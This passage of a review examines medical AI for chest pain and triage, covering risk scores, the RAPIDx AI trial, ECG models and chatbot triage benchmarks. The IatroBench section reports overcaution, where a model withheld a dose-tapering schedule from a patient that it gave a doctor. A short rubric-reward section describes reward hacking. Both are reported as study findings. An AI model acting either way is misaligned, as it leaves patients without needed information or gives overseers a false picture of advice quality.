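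The review *Acute coronary syndromes* (2025) raises the safety concern that the European pathway, which uses two troponin tests an hour apart, had a slightly higher negative predictive value than CoDE-ACS. Among patients in whom the two could be compared, the value at the first test was 99.9% for the pathway and 99.7% for CoDE-ACS, but the pathway ruled out a heart attack in only 27% of patients at that point, compared with 57% for CoDE-ACS. The researchers calculated the CoDE-ACS scores afterwards, so doctors had not used them to manage these patients.

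### Computerised history-taking and the two miss rates

*Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* (Brandberg, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,000 stable patients with chest pain in a Stockholm emergency department. The patients answered questions on a tablet, using a program that follows hand-written rules and doesn't learn from data. The researchers combined the answers with each patient's ECG and troponin to calculate four existing risk scores. Within 30 days, 72 patients had a major adverse cardiac event.

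T-MACS gives a predicted probability, with a cutoff of 2%. The other three scores add up points, so their cutoffs don't imply how much worse a missed event is than an unneeded work-up. Danderyd HEART is the HEART score with a second troponin test after an hour, and EDACS-ADP also uses repeated troponin tests. The last two columns show how many unneeded work-ups each score would avoid per 1,000 patients, compared with working up everyone, after subtracting the harm of the missed events.

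| Score | Sensitivity | Patients ruled out | Events missed | Miss rate among those ruled out | Net saving at a cost ratio of 49 | Net saving at a cost ratio of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEART | 91% | 406 of 727 | 6 | 1.5% | 146 | −267 |
| EDACS-ADP | 94% | 346 of 744 | 4 | 1.2% | 196 | −73 |
| Danderyd HEART | 94% | 416 of 751 | 4 | 1.0% | 288 | 21 |
| T-MACS | 97% | 286 of 838 | 2 | 0.7% | 222 | 103 |

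The HEART score ruled out 406 patients, and six of them (1.5%) had an event. Those six were 9% of all the patients who had an event. These are the two miss rates described earlier, and the first is much lower because it divides the six by a larger group, nearly all of whom had no event. If 20% of patients had an event, the score would still miss 9% of those patients, but the miss rate among patients it ruled out would rise to about 3.6%.

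Brandberg and colleagues consider the second rate more relevant, and it's the one a hospital should limit, because it is the average risk of the people sent home. A score that chose patients at random would fail such a limit here, because about 7% of all patients had an event. But meeting the limit doesn't show which score does the least harm. T-MACS has the lowest miss rate, but if a missed event is 49 times as harmful as an unnecessary work-up, Danderyd HEART does less harm because it spares many more people a work-up. Each score missed only two to six events, so the order could easily be different in another thousand patients.

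The scores look less good when compared with the decisions of the doctors, who didn't see the scores. The doctors sent home 462 patients, two of whom had an event, a miss rate of 0.4%. Following Danderyd HEART would have meant 89 fewer admissions and two more missed events, or about 44 avoided admissions for each extra miss. At a cost ratio of 49, that is slightly worse than what the doctors did. The HEART score would have avoided about 21 admissions for each extra miss. T-MACS would have added 91 admissions without finding any more events.

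Admissions at this hospital also cost less than they usually do elsewhere, because more than half of the admitted patients went to a day-care unit and then home. Avoiding an admission therefore often saved less than the cost of a full work-up.

### RAPIDx AI: a randomised trial with patients' outcomes

The RAPIDx AI trial randomly assigned six South Australian hospitals to use AI decision support that interprets raised troponin, and six to continue as usual. *Machine-Learning for Phenotyping and Prognostication of Myocardial Infarction and Injury* (Khan, Lambrakis and colleagues, 2024) reports that one model first separates sudden injury to the heart muscle from long-standing injury or none, with an AUC of 0.99. It then separates type 1 heart attacks from other sudden injuries, with an AUC of 0.96. Another model predicts death or a heart attack within 30 days, with an AUC of 0.89.

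The first figure, the AUC, is less impressive than it looks because it largely measures how well the model applies the definition of sudden injury. Doctors define sudden injury mainly by how troponin changes, and the model's main inputs are the troponin results.

For the first step, the developers required a negative predictive value of at least 99%, citing the 1% miss rate that doctors commonly accept. But they set no target for the second step, which determines who should have a catheterisation, so nobody specified how many needless catheterisations were acceptable to avoid missing one type 1 heart attack.

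The main analysis covered 3,029 patients with raised troponin and a suspected heart problem. The European Society of Cardiology (2024) gives these results:

| | AI decision support | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or unplanned cardiovascular readmission within 6 months | 408 of 1,568 (26.0%) | 385 of 1,461 (26.4%) |
| Catheterisation, if the tool found no type 1 heart attack | 66 of 1,265 (5.2%) | 112 of 1,186 (9.4%) |
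| Statin prescribed, if the tool found a type 1 heart attack | 248 of 303 (82%) | 187 of 275 (68%) |
| Death or heart attack within 30 days, among all patients sent home from the department | 40 of 4,664 (0.9%) | 48 of 4,350 (1.1%) |

Doctors acted on the tool, but the changes were too small to affect the main outcome much. Statin use rose by about 42 patients. Even if statins had prevented an event within six months in one in ten of them, which is optimistic, there would have been only four fewer events out of about 400.

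There were about 53 fewer catheterisations. The main outcome doesn't count an unneeded catheterisation as harm, so the trial could come out neutral even if the tool had spared patients unneeded procedures. But at a cost ratio of 49, where one missed heart attack counts as much as 49 unneeded catheterisations, a single extra miss would nearly cancel the benefit of avoiding 53. The trial can't rule out an extra miss, because the confidence interval for the hazard ratio (0.86 to 1.14) allows for roughly 50 events more or fewer.

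An exploratory analysis of all 14,131 patients was more favourable. The outcome occurred in 9.4% of patients at hospitals with the tool and 10.4% at the others. Healio's *AI decision support tool did not improve outcomes among patients* (2024) reports a hazard ratio of 0.80 (confidence interval 0.62 to 1.03). A second method, which compares pairs of patients and counts how often the one with decision support did better, gave a statistically significant win ratio of 1.15 (confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27).

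The tool may not have caused this difference. Nearly all of it arose among the 11,000 or so patients outside the main analysis. About 4.8% of these patients had an event with the tool and 6.1% without it. Most of them had normal troponin, so a tool for interpreting raised troponin should have helped them least. With only six hospitals on each side, the two groups of hospitals may have had different patients.

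The trial also reported less than planned. *Re-engineering the clinical approach to suspected cardiac chest pain assessment* (Khan, Lambrakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with 20,000 patients and a main outcome at 12 months. *Human-centred AI for emergency cardiac care* (2025), from the same project, surveyed 24 emergency clinicians about the tool's usability.

### ECG models that call in the catheterisation team

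Patients whose ECG shows ST elevation usually have a blocked artery, and the hospital calls in a team to open it at once. Missing the ST elevation delays treatment. A false alarm calls in the team unnecessarily and may put the patient through a needless catheterisation.

The American College of Cardiology's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025) describes a test of a commercial model called Queen of Hearts on 1,032 patients for whom three American hospitals had called in the team that treats severe heart attacks. Such a heart attack was confirmed in 601 patients, and the other 431 did not have one. The model recognised 553 of the 601 from the first ECG, while standard triage recognised 427. The reported false positive rates, 7.9% for the model and 41.8% for standard triage, are shares of all 1,032 patients. Among the 431 without a severe heart attack, the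 model would have raised a false alarm for 19%.

Tomala and Kłaczyński (2026), in *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*, also report the results at a much lower cutoff, from which the approximate counts follow:

| | Severe heart attacks missed on the first ECG | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Model, cutoff of 0.50 | 48 | 82 |
| Model, cutoff of 0.05 | 27 | 173 |

Lowering the cutoff from the official 0.50 to 0.05 finds 21 more heart attacks but causes 91 more false alarms, or about four for each additional heart attack found. Most cardiologists would probably accept that ratio.

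The team was called at some point for everyone in this study, so standard triage eventually caught all 601. The model's advantage was catching them earlier. The study can't show how many false alarms the model would raise among the much larger number of patients for whom nobody called the team.

Hospitals might also use such a model to cancel alarms, which is riskier. At the official cutoff, it would have cancelled 349 false alarms and 48 real ones, or about seven false alarms for each real one. *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2025) found a worse ratio, about four to one, at a single hospital. The model there would have cancelled 86 of 118 false alarms but, with a sensitivity of 89.2%, also about 20 of 186 real ones. Human specialists working remotely in a Spanish network did better, though they may have had easier cases.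 Herrera and Feu, in *Acute coronary occlusion among cancelled STEMI alerts*, found a blocked artery in 28 (4.2%) of the patients whose alarms the specialists had cancelled, or about 23 correct cancellations for each wrong one.

*AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* (2026) reports that in ARISE, a single-centre randomised trial, the median time from arrival to opening the artery was 82 minutes with AI-read ECGs and 96 minutes without. About nine in ten of the AI's alarms were correct, but it missed about one in ten severe heart attacks, which a cardiologist quoted by MDedge called "a big deal". The review also reports fewer cardiac deaths in the AI group, with an odds ratio of 0.73. However, the comparison of times included only 77 and 68 treated patients in the two groups, and the researchers didn't analyse all patients in the groups they were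 assigned to, which can favour the AI.

Choi and colleagues (2026) compared days on which an emergency department used an AI model with days on which it didn't. With the model, sensitivity was 96.7% instead of 68.3%, and the average time to open the artery was 40 minutes instead of 47. Specificity fell from 84.5% to 75.9%. If one patient in ten had a severe heart attack, there would be about three extra false alarms for each extra heart attack found. The hospital death rate was practically the same, at about 17%.

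### From better sorting to better outcomes

Tomala and Kłaczyński conclude that no trial has yet shown that AI-guided care for acute coronary syndrome reduces deaths, repeat heart attacks or the need for further procedures. For severe heart attacks, the trials may have been too small to show a benefit, since a gain of 7 to 14 minutes would save few lives among a hundred or so patients. For other patients, a better score helps only if it changes what doctors do. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study suggested that more testing helps mainly high-risk patients, so a hospital that already tests nearly all of them could prevent few further deaths by testing more.

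AI could also spare people unneeded work-ups, but ruling out a heart attack sooner doesn't guarantee that patients go home sooner. In 2026, the PRESC1SE-MI trial compared repeating a troponin test after one hour with repeating it after three, without any AI, in 67,624 emergency visits at 20 hospitals. According to Clinical Lab Products, the one-hour pathway was as safe, with death or a new type 1 heart attack in 1.1% of cases, against 1.2% for the three-hour pathway. But patients spent just as long in the department, and no more of them went straight home. CoDE-ACS may have the same problem, because the 61% of patients who could skip a second blood test would still have to wait for a doctor willing to discharge them.

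## Language models that advise on urgency and treatment

A hospital that wants to miss fewer heart attacks can lower a classifier's decision threshold from 5% to 2%. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained to write text, and has no such threshold to adjust. It gives the woman with chest pain a few sentences of advice that don't include a probability. Many people already rely on such advice. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using its ChatGPT Health tool within weeks of its launch in January 2026.

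### What the training rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next word of existing text. The loss is again cross-entropy, averaged over words instead of patients. If a training text contains "go to the emergency department now", raising the predicted probability of "now" from 50% to 90% reduces that word's contribution to the loss by 0.59. The same improvement on a comma reduces the loss just as much. The loss doesn't depend on whether anyone followed the advice or what happened to them.

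Developers then train the model on raters' preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. The training can now penalize harmful advice, but only if raters notice the harm. They can spot a dangerous dose more easily than they can notice that a calm, well-written answer leaves out a test the patient needs, and they rarely find out what happened to the patient.

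### ChatGPT Health and two emergencies

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the tool in the month of its launch. They used 30 scenarios, each in one version with findings such as vital signs and laboratory results and one without, which makes 60 vignettes. They presented each vignette under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family played the symptoms down. The tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Half of the 960 responses concerned cases with a single correct level:

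| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% is 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes about two illnesses. The tool under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. The tool recognised them in all 128 responses. Across both sets, it under-triaged the illness in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in general, because the result depends heavily on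 which illnesses the researchers chose.

None of the scenarios was a clear heart attack. The two closest were chest pain on exertion and palpitations. Of the 64 responses to these two, none under-triaged the patient and 22 gave advice that was too urgent.

Over-triage of mild cases depended mostly on whether the vignette included objective findings. The tool's advice was too urgent in 34% of responses with these findings and in 95% without them. It is reasonable to be more cautious with less information, but a tool that tells nearly everybody with a mild complaint to see a doctor gives them little help in deciding whether to go.

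The study also included borderline cases, in which either of two neighbouring levels of urgency was acceptable. When family played the symptoms down, the advice shifted to a less urgent level in 13.3% of responses, compared with 3.3% otherwise. The odds ratio was 11.7 (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which is larger than the fourfold rise in percentages because it compares odds within the same case. Most of the shifts were between two acceptable levels, since only about three of the 480 borderline responses were less urgent than the acceptable range. In clear cases, such remarks had no detectable effect on under-triage.

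The study also tested whether the tool referred suicidal users to a crisis line. An OpenAI spokesperson said the tool is supposed to do this when a user expresses suicidal intent, according to *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study*. In one scenario, in which the user had a method in mind, the referral appeared in all 16 responses when the scenario left out laboratory values and vital signs, and in none of the 16 when it included them.

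### The effect of the answer format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic version of the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region. They varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer:

| Question and answer | Under-triage in the four emergency vignettes | Acceptable answers in all 60 vignettes |
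|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one letter | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original wording, free text | 35% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 21% | 84.4% |

When the message used the patient's wording, every free-text answer that counted as under-triage fell into the category "within 24 to 48 hours". These answers typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. Two language models graded the free text by its main recommendation and ignored the conditions. When the tested models had to answer the same message with one letter, they all chose the emergency department for ketoacidosis.

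A separate experiment with an asthma case found the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. The researchers can't tell how much the format changed the advice and how much it changed the grading, because the models generated new answers for each format.

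They also had a doctor check a sample of answers, who disagreed that the asthma patient needed emergency care at once. If the doctor is right, 28 of the original 33 errors were not errors. But three doctors and asthma guidelines supported the original label. In the version with test results, the patient's carbon dioxide was also raised, which can mean that someone with asthma is tiring and may soon stop breathing adequately.

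About 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient was asked to check or report. In real use, the patient could reply and the advice could change, but neither study allowed a second message.

### Over-triage and the size of errors in other tests

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that the chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, under-triaged only 23 of 415 emergency cases (5.5%), each time advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The other 763 errors were all over-triage, which affected about 61% of the less urgent cases. A person who needs an appointment within a week may therefore often be told to seek help at once.

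The number of under-triaged patients also doesn't show how long they would wait. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) reports results for 1,185 emergency visits at the most urgent of five levels. One system, PLT, placed 67% of these too low, and another, rPLT, placed 85% too low. The difference is much larger if only errors of two or more levels count: 1.9% against 45.1%. A patient moved from the first level to the second would still be seen quickly, while one moved to the third might be left in the waiting room. (The correct level here is the one on record, which may itself be wrong.)

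Here too, a general score can rank the wrong model highest. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had a lower average F1 score than the leading models but the lowest under-triage rate of any system, at 5.3%.

### NOHARM: errors of omission and commission

A language model's treatment advice to a doctor may include harmful actions (errors of commission) or leave out necessary ones (errors of omission). *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for such advice, based on real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. The expanded 2026 version has 100 cases and ten variants of each, with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

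Three doctors rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. Omitting an action rated 7 to 9 is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 1 to 3 is an error of commission. Errors involving actions rated 1 or 9 are classed as potentially causing severe harm.

The 24 systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The researchers also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing. It made a severe error in 37% of cases, more than any of the systems, but it would have scored perfectly on a benchmark that counted only harmful recommendations.

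Nobody acted on the advice, so these are rates of potential harm. They may be somewhat too high, because the automatic grader often counts an action as omitted if the answer only implies it. Many omissions also concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told.

The main score is an F1 score in which mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Here is an invented example for the woman with chest pain:

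| Action | Experts' view | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the emergency department now | Appropriate | 24 | Included | Omitted |
| Chew an aspirin | Appropriate | 8 | Omitted | Included |
| Don't drive yourself | Appropriate | 1 | Omitted | Included |
| Take ibuprofen for the pain | Harmful | 8 | Included | Omitted |

The F1 formula given earlier still applies, with weights in place of numbers of patients. In Answer 1, the appropriate recommendations weigh 24 and all the recommendations together weigh 32. The three appropriate actions in the table weigh 33, so the score is

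$$F_1=\frac{2\times 24}{32+33}=0.74$$

Answer 2 contains only appropriate recommendations, which weigh 9, so its score is 18/42, or 0.43. Without the weights, Answer 1 would score 0.40 and Answer 2 would score 0.80, even though Answer 2 leaves a possible heart attack untreated. (An answer that recommends the right drug at the wrong dose gets half credit.)

The scores depend heavily on the weights. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, the two answers would score 0.62 and 0.60. Wu and colleagues chose 1, 8 and 24 because small changes to them hardly altered the systems' ranking. These weights therefore aren't an estimate of how much worse a severe harm is for a patient, so a hospital shouldn't use them as cost ratios.

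The researchers also ran a randomised study in which 101 doctors each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI raised their scores, but they still scored lower than leading models working alone. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Plans that included all of its suggestions would have scored higher than both the doctors' actual plans and GPT-5.4's answers to them. The researchers scored written plans, so the study can't show whether patients would have done better.

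Models can also repeat doctors' mistakes. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave models the reasoning of an imaginary colleague who had missed the diagnosis and proposed some harmful next steps. On average, the models repeated 41% of the steps that could cause severe harm and 32% of those that could cause death. Keeping only steps that appeared in more than half of 20 repeated runs reduced these figures to 10% and 5%. This filter might also remove useful suggestions that appear only occasionally.

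### IatroBench: omissions caused by caution

A model may also leave out information for a patient that it would give to a doctor. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) compared answers to similar questions from patients and doctors. In one case, a patient has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years, has ten days of pills left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 warned the patient of this and suggested ways to get a prescription, but refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. It gave a schedule when a psychiatrist asked about such a patient.

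Gringras tested six models on 60 scenarios designed so that the medically correct answer often conflicts with the caution that safety training encourages. Each response received an omission score from 0 to 4 and a commission score from 0 to 3. Average omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, and average commission scores from 0.09 to 0.61. In 22 matched pairs of questions, the omission score was 0.38 points higher for patients than for doctors, excluding GPT-5.2, which often returned no text.

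Measured against a checklist of necessary actions, the models covered 69% of those likely to conflict with safety training when a patient asked and 82% when a doctor did. For other actions, the figures were 71% and 73%. Gringras suggests that training penalizes harmful statements heavily and omissions hardly at all, so a refusal is often the response least likely to be penalized. That would explain the pattern, but the study found no relation between the size of a model's patient-doctor gap and how much safety training Gringras judged it to have had. With only five models, the study was very unlikely to detect one.

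Part of the difference may be appropriate. A psychiatrist can prescribe more pills and watch for seizures. Even according to the benchmark's reference answer, ten days is too short for a safe full withdrawal. The scenarios are also unrepresentative, because Gringras kept only those that triggered caution in at least four models in pilot tests.

The scores depend on which model graded the responses. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, produced the main scores, and Gemini 3 Flash graded the responses separately. Opus found a harmful omission in 551 responses, but Gemini found none in 477 of those. For Opus's own answers, the gap between patients and doctors was 0.65 points when Opus graded them and 0.06 when Gemini did. Two doctors graded 100 responses, and Gemini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Gemini's grades still show a gap of 0.22 points across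 the models, though most of it comes from Llama 4. The benchmark is good evidence that caution can lead a model to withhold information a patient needs, but it doesn't establish how often this happens or how many people it harms.

### Costs in the reward

Developers can include such errors in training by rewarding answers according to a list of criteria. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, has 48,562 criteria written by 262 doctors, according to *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025). Another model checks which criteria an answer meets. Each criterion met adds points for desirable content or subtracts them for undesirable content, and the score is the total divided by the highest possible number of points. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes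 training models on 4,000 of these conversations, using the criteria to calculate the reward.

The points then act as error costs. Suppose that sending a patient to the emergency department earns 10 points in a real emergency and loses 2 points in a mild case. The implied cost ratio is 5, so the model gets the highest expected reward by sending anyone whose risk of an emergency is above 1 in 6. But dividing each score by the conversation's possible points can change this ratio. If the emergency conversation has 50 possible points and the mild one has 20, the gain becomes 0.2 and the loss becomes 0.1. The ratio then falls to 2 and the threshold rises to 1 in 3, even though the original points are the same.

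The model may also learn to get higher scores without giving better advice, which is known as reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied this in medical training runs and found the same patterns, though weaker, when it repeated its analysis on HealthBench. About 76% of HealthBench's criteria check that an answer contains something. These criteria should discourage omissions but could also encourage long answers in which the urgent advice is hard to find.

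For triage, a developer can simply reward finding emergencies more than avoiding false alarms. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) uses a language model to improve a triage program step by step, keeping versions with a high score:

$$0.85\times\text{accuracy}+0.15\times\text{share of emergencies found}$$

How strongly the second term guards against missed emergencies depends on how common emergencies are. If a share $\pi$ of cases are emergencies, missing one lowers the score $1+0.15/(0.85\,\pi)$ times as much as a false alarm does. That ratio is 1.7 if a quarter of cases are emergencies and 2.8 if a tenth are, far below the 49 used for chest pain in earlier examples.

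*CRS-Triage* (2026) tested several ratios of the under-triage penalty to the over-triage penalty in a model that assigns urgency levels to emergency patients. Higher ratios consistently reduced under-triage but increased over-triage. The researchers chose a ratio of 3, at which the model under-triaged 9.6% of patients in one of the two datasets. Cost-weighted training of classifiers involves the same trade-off, and a lower decision threshold might have worked as well.

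Different health systems may need to weigh triage errors differently. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a triage benchmark for Nigerian primary care, scores models under three cost tables. In one, the penalty for missing an emergency is 50. Another, for regions where the large hospitals are nearly full, sets a penalty of 8 for an unnecessary urgent referral and penalizes missed emergencies less than the first table does.

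### Asking for a probability

Developers can also avoid retraining by asking the model for a probability and applying the costs to it. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this with the ChatGPT Health vignettes. They asked a model in one conversation how likely the patient was to need emergency care, and in another what the patient should do. They then found the probability threshold that best explained the model's recommendations and converted it into a cost ratio.

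The main models' probabilities ranked the patients well, with AUCs from 0.95 to 0.99. Without being told how harmful each kind of error would be, models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5 found 94% to 100% of the emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health had found 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients. Even combining the newer models' lowest detection rate with their highest false alarm rate gives only about three extra false alarms for each extra emergency found, compared with ChatGPT Health.

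The researchers then told the models how much worse a missed emergency was than an unneeded visit. When told it was 5 or 10 times worse, GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, found roughly 50% more emergencies than the tool had, without making more unneeded referrals. When the researchers also counted borderline cases as emergencies, the gain was roughly 30%, with slightly more unneeded referrals. A lower threshold alone would normally increase false alarms, so the tool must also have used its information poorly or differed from GPT-5-mini in some other way.

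GPT-5.4 followed the instructions closely, but GPT-5-mini hardly responded to them when it had to answer without reasoning first. The Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios such as 100. This is a serious limitation for chest pain, because the median emergency clinician's answer in the survey described earlier implied a ratio of 399.

Applying the threshold outside the model avoids the problem, but most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. Yamin and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals choose the cutoff that does the least harm on cases their own doctors have reviewed. Those cases would have to be more varied than this study's. Its 64 emergencies all come from the same four vignettes about asthma and ketoacidosis, so a cutoff that works for them may fail for heart attacks.

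The probability of an emergency is also different from a model's confidence in its answer. In the psychiatric study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. Some newer models may do better. *ELICITED* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 gave lower confidence when they badly under-triaged a patient.

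Even a well-calibrated chatbot would struggle to rule out a heart attack, because a person at home usually has no ECG or troponin result to give it. With a threshold of 2%, it would probably have to advise most people with new chest pain to get examined. This advice would look like over-triage afterwards, but it would be right given the information available at the time.

### Fixed rules for escalation

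Telephone nurses already work with rules that limit their discretion. They go through a list of questions, starting with symptoms that would require an ambulance, and the first "yes" decides the advice. One alarming symptom therefore outweighs any number of reassuring answers. The questions and their order reflect how harmful different errors would be, although nobody has to state a ratio between those harms.

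Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, had GPT-5.2 apply such rules. The model picks one of 314 guidelines and answers its questions from a nurse's notes, and ordinary software then finds the first "yes". They compared this with asking GPT-5.2 for its advice directly and with letting it read the chosen guideline before answering:

| Method | Correct advice | Under-triage | Over-triage |
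|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 with the guideline to read | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 answering each question, with the fixed rule | 95% | 4% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, and most of the improvement came from giving the model the guideline. But the test strongly favoured the system, because the people who wrote the guidelines also wrote the 566 scenarios, each to test one of their own questions. On two sets of vignettes from other researchers, the system was right only 41% and 58% of the time.

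Much of the problem was missing information, because the system treats any symptom that the notes don't mention as absent. If the woman with chest pain hasn't said that the pain spreads to her arm, the answer to that question is "no", and the system may move on to less urgent advice. In over half of the errors in the first outside set, the system found no "yes" at all and gave no advice. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can mark an answer as unknown and then ask the caller or pass the case to a nurse.
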